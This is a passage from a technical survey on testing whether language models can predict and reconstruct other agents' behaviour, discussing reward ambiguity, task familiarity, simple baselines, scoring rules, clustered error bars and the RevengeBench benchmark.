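Fu and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate the human demonstrations for their simulated hand, and mixed its behaviour with the originals in equal parts. If someone separated the two again, telling the person from the imitator would be a hard and interesting test. With human data, though, nobody can put the person back into a chosen state to see what they would have done.

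Programs are also convenient target agents, and Rahmani and colleagues assembled 40 for each game after removing near-duplicates. Language models can be target agents too, but using them creates other complications.

### Why goals are hard to recover from behaviour

An agent's behaviour may not determine its reward function, so if we ask the evaluated model for that function, its answer could differ from the one used in training and still fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer rewards from optimal behaviour and found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

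A less trivial example has three rooms in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, moves to a neighbouring room at every step, and finishes when it enters C. A reward counts for 0.9 times as much with each step of delay. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Move | Reward for reaching C | Reward with a costly last step |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |

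With either function, the best plan is to walk straight to C. The total is also the same, since 0 + 0.9 × 1 and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) both equal 0.9. So an observer who sees the agent walk to C can't tell whether it gains or loses something by entering.

The example uses potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it gives zero to states that end the episode. In the example, γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 for room B and 0 for the others. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state. The agent can't affect its starting state, so the best plan doesn't change.

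Even unlimited data can leave an agent's reward ambiguous. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected for several kinds of agent and evidence. For agents that choose at random but favour better actions, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that knowing the entire policy still leaves one number per state undetermined, which would mean 121 numbers on a grid of 121 squares. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions. It also allows for arbitrary changes to the reward in situations the agent never gets into, since its behaviour can't reveal the reward there.

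How much this ambiguity matters depends on the question. Skalse and colleagues point out that it is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. Both functions in the three-room example predict the same walk, so it is fair to ask about the next move but not about the reward for entering C.

In other cases, a change to the environment can separate the candidates. Suppose one MountainCar agent loses a point for every step until the episode ends, while another gets a single reward at the flag, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. Both do best by reaching the flag as fast as possible. If the episode also ended at the left edge of the valley, the agent that loses points would take whichever exit was quicker, while the other would still head for the flag. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work that also found less ambiguity after combining behaviour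 from several tasks.

A fair test of goals would therefore show the agent in several layouts and offer a few candidate goals that predict different behaviour in at least one of them. The agents also have to adapt when the layout changes. The planners in the grid experiments work out a new route on every grid, but a network trained on ordinary MountainCar would probably drive past the new exit, so the researcher would have to retrain it or use a planner.

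### Tasks the models already know

MountainCar, Acrobot and LunarLander are standard teaching examples, and their solutions are widely available online. Lu and colleagues took most of their task descriptions from the public documentation. Even if the recordings are new, a model that has memorized a good solution can predict a good agent's actions.

Current models know these solutions well. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a small network that never got the car to the flag. Claude edited the weights without running the network and raised its success rate from 0% to 100%, measured over 1,024 episodes. Starting from blank networks, it also wrote controllers that beat briefly trained networks in four of five environments. All the edited and newly written networks implemented textbook controllers.

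Removing a task's name may not hide it, because the number of inputs and actions can reveal it. Kundu padded four classic control tasks to eight inputs and four actions so that they would look alike, without realising at first that LunarLander has this shape. When Claude tried to identify the task from a network's weights, it answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, whichever task the network had learned. With ten inputs and five actions, Claude named another benchmark of that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. Like the weights, a history reveals how many state variables and actions there are.

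Introducing new names, different physics or unusual goals can show how much a model depends on familiarity. A drop in the score after any of these changes is easy to misread.

The researcher can remove the name of the task and give the actions arbitrary labels, but the choice of labels affects the result. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in the rules of 35 games and found only a mild drop in performance. Ordinary dictionary words lowered performance the most, probably because their usual meanings clashed with the rules, and random strings lowered it the least.

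*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) examined this method on 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems behave. After renaming, Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers fell from 28% to 18%. But the grading required exact names that were missing from most of the task descriptions. When Bisharat and colleagues instead graded what the answers did, the drop was only about three percentage points, and for GPT-5 it disappeared.

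They then trained two copies of a model on different halves of the tasks, so that each task was new to one of the copies. Renaming lowered scores on unseen tasks too, by 4.9 points in one family of models and 1.3 in another. Memory of those training examples can't explain a drop on tasks outside them, so some of the drop probably occurs because strange names are harder to work with. A test of agent models could make a similar comparison by renaming both MountainCar and a newly invented task of similar difficulty. If scores fell by 12 points on MountainCar and five on the new task, only the extra seven would suggest familiarity.

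A score that stays the same is also ambiguous. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe about as well as the original. Their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game from its rules, at least when the disguise was mild. Models could also recognise a disguised version of the car in a valley, since the formula for the car's motion is recognisable under any name.

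**Different physics.** Gravity in MountainCar never exceeds 0.0025, so raising the engine's force from 0.001 to 0.003 lets the car drive straight up the hill. The researcher can train new agents in this version, give the evaluated model the new formula in the prompt, and check whether it still predicts that the agents will back up first. If it does, it is probably following the textbook solution.

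A smaller drop is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar version may need more careful reasoning. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested older models on standard tasks and on versions with changed assumptions. The models overfitted to the standard versions, but those that did well on the standard versions generally did well on the changed ones too. The study concludes that models can both reason and recite, so a drop doesn't mean the whole original score came from memory.

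An agent could be trained to pursue an unusual goal, such as parking at the bottom of the valley or staying on the left slope for as long as possible. If the prompt doesn't mention the goal, the model has to infer it from the history. The recorded rewards may reveal the goal, so the researcher should decide whether to show them. A low score could mean that the model keeps assuming the usual goal, that it can't infer a goal from so little evidence, or that it can't work out how to pursue this one. Repeating the test with the goal stated in the prompt would help separate these explanations, because a model that still fails must have trouble with more than inferring the goal.

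All of these changes concern knowledge of the task, so a model could do well on every one by being good at solving new problems, while ignoring the individual agent. The strongest design would put two agents with different habits into an unfamiliar version of the task and ask the model about the same states after showing it each agent's history.

### What to record about each dataset

Much of this is impossible to reconstruct later from a file of states and actions, so whoever builds the test should write it down at the start:

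- **Agents:** how many there are, and which agent produced each episode. For trained agents, this includes the algorithm, the random seed and the point in training.
- **Skill:** each agent's average total reward, next to that of a random agent and the best known agent.
- **Stability:** whether the policy changed during recording, whether it uses memory and how much of its behaviour is random.
- **Disagreement:** how often each pair of agents chooses different actions in the test states, and for continuous actions, how large a difference counts.
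- **Access to the policies:** whether researchers can still run the agents in new states.
- **Information:** what the agent could see, and what the evaluated model sees, including any rewards.
- **Goals:** the reward function and discount factor used in training, whether the prompt reveals them, and which other goals would explain the same behaviour.
- **Size:** the number of separate episodes as well as the number of steps.
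- **Familiarity:** when the task, its solutions and the recordings became public, and any changes to the names, physics or goals.

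## Scoring predictions against simple rules

Even with well-chosen agents and questions, an accuracy of 87% is hard to interpret without a *baseline*, the score of a simple rule. That accuracy is impressive if the best simple rule gets 40%, but poor if a rule that ignores the agent's habits gets 97%. The choice of baseline can therefore change what a result seems to show.

### Four simple rules

Four rules are cheap enough to run on every dataset:

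- **Uniform guess:** choose among the possible actions with equal probability.
- **Most common action:** always name the action that occurs most often in other recordings of the task.
- **Repeat the last action:** predict that the agent will do what it has just done.
- **Frequency count:** tally what this agent did earlier in the history, in similar states if there are enough of them, and name the most frequent action.

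Suppose a MountainCar agent pushed right six times while the car moved right, then left four times while it rolled back, and the car has just started moving right again. A rule that repeats the last action predicts a push left. A rule that chooses the agent's most common action from the steps when the car was moving right predicts a push right, which is correct for an agent that always pushes in the direction of motion.

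The frequency count is a borderline case because it uses information about the individual agent, which makes it a crude agent model. If a language model can't beat the count, it may have learned something about the agent, but no more than the count provides.

### Correcting for guessing

A simple formula puts scores with different baselines on one scale:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

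*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) uses this correction to compare multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options. A corrected score of 0 means the model does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. In MountainCar, Llama 3 70B's next-action accuracy is 0.871 and the guessing baseline is 0.333, so its corrected score is (0.871 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.81. The table shows corrected scores for the next-action averages that Lu and colleagues reported.

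| Task | Uniform guess | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 33.3% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Acrobot | 33.3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The baseline for Pendulum is 10%, the score expected from guessing among ten bins. Llama 3 70B's 12% is only slightly better than guessing, and Llama 3 8B does worse. A score clearly below chance is worth investigating because it usually has a specific cause, such as answers in the wrong format or a tendency to name an action that the agent rarely takes.

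Some versions of the formula hide such cases. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares several options, including one that replaces every negative score with zero. Llama 3 8B would then look the same as a random guesser. Replacing negative scores also inflates averages, because a guesser lands slightly above the baseline on some datasets and slightly below it on others by chance, and the low scores would no longer offset the high ones.

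### How well copying can do

Lu and colleagues compare their models only with guessing. In MountainCar, repeating the last action is probably a much stronger rule. If the agent changes its action three times in 100 steps, copying is right on 96 of the 99 steps that have a previous action, or 97%. The three changes are an assumption, because Lu and colleagues do not report how often the agent switched. If the assumption is roughly right, copying scores higher than every average in the study's MountainCar results, though it requires no knowledge of the task or the agent. Llama 3 70B's 87.1% would beat copying only if the agent changed its action at least 13 times in 100 steps. That is possible, because trained networks sometimes switch rapidly between actions. Anyone with the recordings could check by counting the changes.

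With a baseline of 97%, Llama 3 70B's corrected score would be about −3.3. The formula becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 1, because the rule makes only three mistakes in 100 steps and each extra mistake by the model lowers the score by a third of a point. A separate score for the steps on which the agent changes its action is more useful, since copying the previous action gets none of these right. The other steps also need a score, because a model that predicted a change at every step would do badly on them. But five episodes would contain only 15 changes, which is too few for a reliable result.

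This difficulty is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's recorded behaviour. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They describe a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The driver brakes at every step until the light changes, then accelerates at every step. A program that copies the previous action predicts all but one of these actions correctly, but if it drove the car, it would never move.

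Wen and colleagues also trained networks to imitate experts controlling six simulated robots, giving each network the two latest observations. In all six cases, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's next action was from the expert's past actions. Some imitators never started moving. Earlier studies had found that giving an imitator a longer history could improve its predictions of an expert's recorded actions but make it worse at the task. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes the same weakness in newer driving systems.

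Copying would also explain why the models in the original test gained so little from more than a few steps of history. Copying requires only one step, so the result is at least as consistent with copying as with learning about the agent.

Researchers can test for this by removing everything from the history except the actions. Oh and Gobet (2026) did something similar in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using language models they had trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They put results on a scale where 1 is the accuracy with the full prompt and 0 is chance. Across 27 experiments, the average was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when they also replaced what the participants had seen and the outcomes of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when little more than the past choices remained.

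So past choices alone were not enough on average, though the models had learned from complete prompts, and the unfamiliar format may explain part of the drop below chance. Oh and Gobet also confirm an earlier finding that past choices alone support accurate predictions in two of the tasks, both sequential. Whether copying works depends on the dataset, so each dataset needs its own check, especially control tasks in which the agent repeats an action for many steps.

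### When one action dominates

Always predicting an agent's most common action is a strong baseline when the agent strongly favours that action. In *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments*, Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three models built for controlling robots to predict what expert agents did in 16 simple video games. Because some actions were far more frequent than others, they recommend macro recall. For each action, they calculate how often the model predicted it when the agent took it, then average these rates so that rare actions count as much as common ones.

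A rule that always predicts the same action has 100% recall on that action and 0% on the others. Most of these games have nine or ten actions, so the rule's macro recall would be 10% or 11%. GPT-4.1 scored roughly the same, with about 11% on the simpler games and about 7% on several harder ones. It correctly predicted 40% of the moves to the right but only about 1% of several other actions.

The most common action can also be an artefact of the data. Guruprasad and colleagues suspect that "do nothing" was overrepresented in their recordings because it served as a default label for expert actions outside a game's valid range.

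They also count invalid answers, such as actions that don't exist in the game or probabilities that don't sum to 1. On some games, more than 80% of GPT-4o's answers were invalid, and its accuracy improved notably when they excluded those answers. A test should report the share of invalid answers alongside accuracy, because failing to follow the answer format is different from failing to predict the agent.

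### Predicting several variables at once

Chance levels also matter for dynamics prediction, where each state variable can increase, decrease or stay the same. If the model has to get every variable right, a random guess is correct 11% of the time with MountainCar's two variables, 0.14% with Acrobot's six and 0.015% with LunarLander's eight.

The original test apparently used this rule, though the study's appendix does not say so outright. The appendix mentions an "accuracy classification score" for the predicted changes and a separate accuracy for each variable.

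Such a rule would account for part of the drop in accuracy that Lu and colleagues attribute to more complex tasks. Llama 3 70B predicted the next state correctly 40.7% of the time in MountainCar and 0.4% of the time in Acrobot. If its errors on different variables were independent, 40.7% would correspond to about 64% accuracy per variable. The same accuracy per variable would give only 6.7% in Acrobot, without any loss of skill. The actual 0.4% corresponds to about 40% per variable, so the model did get worse, but by much less than the drop from 40.7% to 0.4% suggests.

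The calculation is rough because the errors are unlikely to be independent. The true chance level may also be higher. If the variables rarely stay exactly the same, guessing only between "increases" and "decreases" will be right about 25% of the time in MountainCar and 1.6% in Acrobot. Llama 3 70B's Acrobot score is below that 1.6%.

For the robot-arm tasks, which have 25 state variables, the models' accuracy was zero. This is unsurprising, because even a model that was right about each variable 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 25 right only 7% of the time. Averaging the accuracy over the variables avoids the problem, because the chance level stays at a third however many variables there are. The same applies to actions with several parts, such as a robot arm's, which consists of four numbers. With ten bins for each number, a random guess gets all four right once in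 10,000 attempts.

### Answer formats and near misses

The way a model has to express its answer can matter as much as its ability to predict. For Pendulum, Lu and colleagues graded bins and exact values equally strictly, by sorting the values into the same ten bins. These are the best accuracies:

| Model | Choosing a bin | Naming a number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 47.7% |

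Llama 3 8B's corrected score rises from 0.01 when it chooses a bin to 0.42 when it gives a number. It seems unable to predict what the agent will do if only the bin score is considered, but it is only nine percentage points behind GPT-3.5 when it gives numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest that choosing a bin takes extra arithmetic. If so, the bin format partly measures arithmetic, and it is better to ask for a number and have a program find the bin.

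Random guessing may be too weak a baseline for either format. A pendulum that is already upright needs only small pushes, so one or two bins near zero may contain a large share of the actions. If one bin contained 40% of them, always naming that bin would match GPT-3.5's best result with bins.

The best accuracy across several settings also overstates performance, because the winning setting may have scored highest partly by chance. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) propose comparing it with the best accuracy from an equal number of random guessers. On 100 questions with two options, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average, compared with 50% for a single guesser. When they chose the best of up to 200 prompts for small language models, 255 of 288 results beat the ordinary random baseline, but 56 of those did not beat the stricter one.

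Pendulum has about 150 questions. The best history sizes in the study take seven different values across models and tasks, which suggests that at least seven settings were tried. If seven guessers answered at random, the best of them would score about 13% on average, so Llama 3 8B's 10.9% is not evidence of skill, but its 47.7% is far too high to be luck.

The choice of format can even reverse a ranking. Qian and colleagues compared six small language models, each trained on a different collection of Norwegian text, under two reasonable sets of choices about answer format, scoring and averaging. The two sets ranked the models in largely opposite orders. For small models, measuring the probability the model gave to the full text of each answer was more informative than having it choose a letter, but this advantage shrank for larger models. A format that suits one generation of models may therefore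 disadvantage another, so trying at least two formats is safer.

Bins also ignore how close a prediction is to the agent's action. For example, an action between −1 and 1 might be divided into ten bins of width 0.2. If the agent's action is 0.19, a prediction of 0.21 is wrong because it falls into the next bin, while 0.01 counts as correct although it is nine times as far away. A graded score avoids this by measuring the distance between the prediction and the action, as Rahmani and colleagues do in *RevengeBench*. One such score divides the distance by the full range of 2 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.99 for the prediction of 0.21 and 0.91 for 0.01.

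Such scores look high even for useless predictions. If the agent's actions are spread evenly over the range, always answering 0 scores 0.75 on average. The correction formula also applies here, with 0.75 as the baseline.

Distances are also misleading when an agent has two very different options. If it pushes fully left or fully right with equal probability, predicting 0 minimises the average squared distance, even though the agent never takes that action. A model should be able to give a probability for each option in such cases.

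### Agents that act at random

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts agents that choose at random. If an agent goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, whatever the state, the best possible accuracy is 70%. A model that is certain the agent will go left achieves this, and so does a model that has the probabilities exactly right.

Two common measures take the probabilities into account, and lower is better for both. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting the action taken as 1 and the others as 0. If a model gives left a probability of 70% and right 30%, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 when the agent goes left and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 when it goes right. Log loss, which Rabinowitz and colleagues used for their observer, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the action taken. Here it is −ln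 0.7, or 0.36, for left and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, for right.

This table shows the long-run averages for several forecasts of this agent, along with a similar measure that adds up absolute instead of squared differences.

| Forecast for left | Accuracy | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
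| 100% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 | infinite |

If an action has a true probability of 70%, a model gets the best average Brier score and log loss by predicting 70%, but the best average absolute error by predicting the action with certainty. Guruprasad and colleagues use the absolute error, which runs from 0 to 2, and report more than 1.70 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on all the games. Giving ten actions equal probability would result in an error of 1.8, so these models were close to guessing by this measure as well.

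Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. If the agent takes even one action that the model gave zero probability, the average log loss becomes infinite, so testers usually set a small minimum probability. The Brier score is easier to use when models output rounded probabilities such as 0% and 100%.

Judging a log loss requires knowing the lowest value any forecast could reach. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the model's forecast with the agent's actual probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's expected log loss minus the lowest possible one. It is 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15 for the 90% forecast and zero for a perfect forecast. Researchers can often read an artificial agent's probabilities directly from its policy. For people, they have to estimate the lowest possible log loss. Oh and Gobet propose using their trained models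 for this, but only for the kinds of experiment they trained them on.

Probabilities can also be informative about agents that don't act at random. A model's probability for the right action can rise from 10% to 45% without changing its accuracy, because the model may still give another action a higher probability. Qian and colleagues found that, for tracking models during training, the probability of the correct answer was more informative than the alternatives in 93% of comparisons for small models and 63% for larger ones. When a model's developer doesn't provide access to these probabilities, a tester can ask the model to state them, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers.

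### How much evidence an episode contains

Neighbouring steps resemble each other, and some episodes are easier than others throughout, so five episodes of 100 steps provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated questions would. The effective number of independent observations is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of questions, m is the number per episode, and ρ is the correlation between the scores on two steps of the same episode. With a correlation of 0.2, this gives 500 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 24.

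At 80% accuracy, treating all 500 steps as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 percentage points. With 24 observations, the interval is about ±16 points, and many differences between models would be too small to detect.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from the data. A cluster is a group of related questions, such as the steps of one episode. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the method multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. If the scores tend to be high or low together, the sum of these products is positive and the standard error grows. In one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44.

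Another way to do this is to repeatedly draw whole clusters at random and recalculate the score, as the software library in *evalci* (2026) does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits a statistical model in which each cluster has its own level of difficulty. None of these methods can make up for having only five episodes, because five are too few to reliably estimate how much episodes differ.

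Adding episodes helps far more than lengthening them. Ten questions from each of 50 episodes also make 500 questions, but with the same correlation they are equivalent to about 179 independent observations instead of 24. Asking the model the same question several times reduces the randomness in its answers but does not add episodes.

A fixed-history test makes two models easier to compare because both answer the same questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question, since hard questions tend to lower both scores. If each model's standard error is 8 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, compared with 11 if the models had answered unrelated questions. A simple rule can replace one of the models, so this is the best way to check whether a language model beats copying.

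Researchers can treat each episode as a cluster when the claim is about one agent. To claim that a model can predict agents in general, they have to treat each agent as a cluster, so 1,000 episodes from a single agent count as one cluster.

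## Asking for the whole policy and allowing experiments

Next-action prediction tests a language model on one state at a time. A researcher can instead ask the model to write a program that takes any state and predicts the agent's action. The program is a hypothesis about the agent's whole policy. The researcher can run it on thousands of states the model never saw, including states where two agents would choose different actions, and read it to find the rule behind each prediction.

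### Writing the policy as a program

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, compared this approach with asking for the next action. Their main target agents moved around a grid following hand-written scripts, such as patrolling or collecting all the green blocks. A language model watched an agent and wrote many candidate programs, which Jha and colleagues then weighted by Bayes' rule:

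weight of a program ∝ prior weight × probability of the observed actions under that program

Each program predicts one action per state. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies the program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02, so one mistake reduces a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted the step correctly.

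The weighted programs predicted the agents' behavior better than direct questioning did, both one step and several steps ahead. After 20 steps in one grid, they also predicted the agent's behavior in a different grid better than the alternatives did, though less accurately than in the original. Running a finished program takes almost no compute, whereas direct questioning needs a new answer from the language model at every step. The language models had at most 16 billion parameters, so these results are evidence about the method rather than about what current models can do.

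Researchers can inspect diagrams as well as code. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) converted recordings of a language-model agent into a diagram of states with the probabilities of moving between them.

### How RevengeBench works

RevengeBench (Rahmani and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest test of this kind so far. Its target agents come from the tournament in *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), where eight language models competed by writing programs to play games.

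Rahmani and colleagues chose 40 programs per game from almost 15,000 entries, leaving out broken ones and varying the author and complexity. These programs then played each other to earn Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from wins and losses. The 15 highest-rated programs in each of five games became the hidden targets, 75 in all. Weaker programs would make poor targets because they often follow trivial rules, such as always folding in poker.

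The *action distance* measures how far the recovered program's action is from the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Game | What the program controls | Action distance |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | A snake on a grid | 0 for the same direction, 1 for any other |
| Halite | Many cells on a map | Share of cells with different commands |
| Poker | Folding, calling and raising | 1 if only one folds, otherwise based on the size of the bets |
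| RoboCode | A tank's movement, aim and firepower | Average difference across five controls |
| RobotRumble | A team of robots | For each robot, 0.5 for a wrong direction and 1 for a wrong type of action |

In poker, the distance between bets is measured on a logarithmic scale. For a player with 1,000 chips, raising by 90 instead of 100 gives a distance of about 0.015, and folding instead of raising gives a distance of 1.

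Each run has five rounds. At the start of a round, the evaluated model receives recordings of 20 games between the target and other programs, plus a list of states where its current program would have acted differently. It then has 30 steps to analyse the recordings and edit its program. In the active version, it can also write up to five *probes* per round, which are opponents designed to draw informative behaviour out of the target. The model can't place the target in an arbitrary state, so it has to create the situations it wants to test through play.

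The score is the share of the initial distance that the model closes:

share closed = 1 − (lowest average distance in any round) / (average distance of the starter program)

If the simple starter program has an average distance of 0.60 and the model's best attempt has 0.15, the model has reduced the distance by 75%. Scoring the best round instead of the last favors the models, because the final program was worse than an earlier one for between 16% and 55% of targets, depending on the model.

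As in a fixed-history test, the recovered program's mistakes don't affect which states it receives, so a program that scores well might still play differently from the target if it played a whole game itself.

### A round of BattleSnake

Rahmani and colleagues describe one round in which GPT-5 worked on a BattleSnake target. It began with the states where its program and the target had moved differently. It then wrote a probe, a snake that chooses among safe moves in a fixed order of preference. A predictable opponent makes the target's own preferences easier to see.

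GPT-5 sorted the target's moves by direction, position and food location to check whether the target was heading for the food. One move didn't fit, because the target went up where a simple food-chasing rule suggested left.

A tie could explain this. If the food is two squares to the left and two squares up, moving left or up shortens the path from four squares to three, so the target needs some other way to choose. GPT-5 examined a state where both moves led closer to the food, and revised its rule to discard unsafe moves, choose the move that leads closest to the nearest food, and prefer vertical moves in a tie. It added this rule to its program and planned to check it against the next round's games.

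Revisions can also make a program worse. Over five rounds of BattleSnake, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini started with a good hypothesis, replaced it with a worse one and recovered by the last round.

### Results in the five games

Across the twelve models, the average share of distance closed ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 72% for GPT-5. These scores also depend on the tools and on how much the model reasons. GPT-5.5 at low effort had an average distance of 0.15 with the standard tools and 0.12 with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. At high effort with Codex, the distance fell to 0.08, which corresponds to closing 83% of the distance.

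The table shows the best results in each game, along with those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, the only model that Rahmani and colleagues ran five times on every target. Consistency is close to 1 if the same targets are easy or hard in every run, and close to 0 if the differences between targets are mostly noise.

| Game | Best with standard tools | GPT-5.5, Codex, high effort | Gemma 4 31B (95% interval) | Gemma's consistency |
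|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 78% (GPT-5) | 81% | 66% (55–78%) | 0.81 |
| Halite | 73% (GPT-5.4-mini) | 82% | 63% (56–69%) | 0.07 |
| Poker | 82% (GPT-5.5, low effort) | 87% | 69% (56–80%) | 0.85 |
| RoboCode | 73% (GPT-5) | 74% | 34% (28–40%) | 0.41 |
| RobotRumble | about 71% (three models) | 89% | 31% (22–39%) | 0.19 |

The ranking in Halite is unusual. GPT-5.4-mini closed 73% of the distance and the small Gemma 4 26B-A4B closed 67%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 closed 61% to 66% with the standard tools. The same Gemma model closed only 5% in RobotRumble.

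The Halite reversal may be due to chance. Gemma 4 31B's final distance had a standard deviation of about 0.21 across repeated runs on a Halite target. If other models vary as much, the difference between two models' averages over 15 targets has a standard error of about 0.21 × √(2/15), or 0.08. GPT-5.4-mini's average distance was only 0.10 lower than GPT-5's. Rahmani and colleagues recommend several runs for close comparisons in Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble.

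RoboCode programs evidently behave much alike, so a high score in that game is weak evidence that a model has learned one program's habits. As a baseline, Rahmani and colleagues drew five programs at random from the pool and kept the one closest to the target. Its average distance was 0.10, and of the four models they compared with it in detail, only GPT-5 did better, at 0.08. The starter program's distance appears to be about 0.29, so the random draw would close roughly two thirds of that distance without learning anything about the target. In the other four games, the baseline was usually much worse than the models.

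Some low scores reflect trouble with programming. GPT-oss-120b had at least one failed submission in 23% of its runs, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did in 44%. A model might understand an agent well and still fail to write working code.

Stronger targets were not noticeably harder to recover. The rank correlation between a target's Elo rating and how hard the target was to recover was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But all the targets came from the top of their pools and were close in strength. In RoboCode their ratings span 79 points, so by the usual Elo formula the strongest target would beat the weakest only about 61% of the time. The correlation therefore doesn't establish whether weak programs are easier to recover than strong ones.

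### Whether experiments helped

Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without probes. They report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their table of average distances shows worse results with probes in five, so the count can't be above 15. The average gain was small, at 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, 0.052, and GPT-5 gained 0.013. The averages for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B hardly changed, but GPT-5.4-mini's distance in BattleSnake rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with probes.

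The quality of the probes may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake probe that avoided walls and other snakes, so that games would last longer and show the target in more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Probes that crash also use up the budget and provide no evidence.

In principle, some questions can be settled only by acting. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two systems. Both start by showing "left" or "right" at random, and an observer can then wait or run. Waiting produces another random signal in either system. Running makes one system repeat its first signal, while the other still shows a random one. An observer who always waits will never learn which system it faces.

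A gain from probing is still hard to interpret, because probes also supply extra games. The model may benefit from more data, from more informative data, or from having to think about what to test. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) separated some of these effects in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* by asking GPT-4o, an older model, to work out hidden programs, rules for strings of symbols, and equations. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own tests. It did worse when it only read the results of tests chosen in an earlier run than when it designed the tests itself. RevengeBench lacks this comparison, but could add it by giving a model the recordings from another run's probes.

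Evidence from newer models also suggests that designing experiments is hard. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, asked models to find out why a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, was producing less than before. Each model could run 15 experiments. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that affected the true cause in 94% of cases, but tried a working repair in only 50%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 59% and 39%. A simple script that tested controls in order of their correlation with output repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra's average of 53%. These systems are not agents, but a model that probes an agent also has to decide what to vary and by how much.

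Rahmani and colleagues also tried replacing the raw recordings with written summaries of the target's apparent rules. GPT-5.4-mini's average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, while GPT-5's barely changed. In Halite, however, all four models did better with summaries than with recordings, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's distance fell from 0.52 to 0.20. A Halite action can involve hundreds of cells, so a short summary may be easier to use than the full data.

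Revising a program over several rounds also worked better on average than choosing the best of five independent attempts. Without probes, GPT-5's average distance was 0.16 when it could revise its program and 0.23 when it could not revise.

### Whether the model recovered the same mechanism

A program can match the target's recorded actions while following a different rule. Suppose the BattleSnake target breaks ties by moving towards open space. If the open space was above or below the snake in every recorded tie, GPT-5's rule that the target prefers vertical moves would fit perfectly. It would fail in ties where the open space was to the side.

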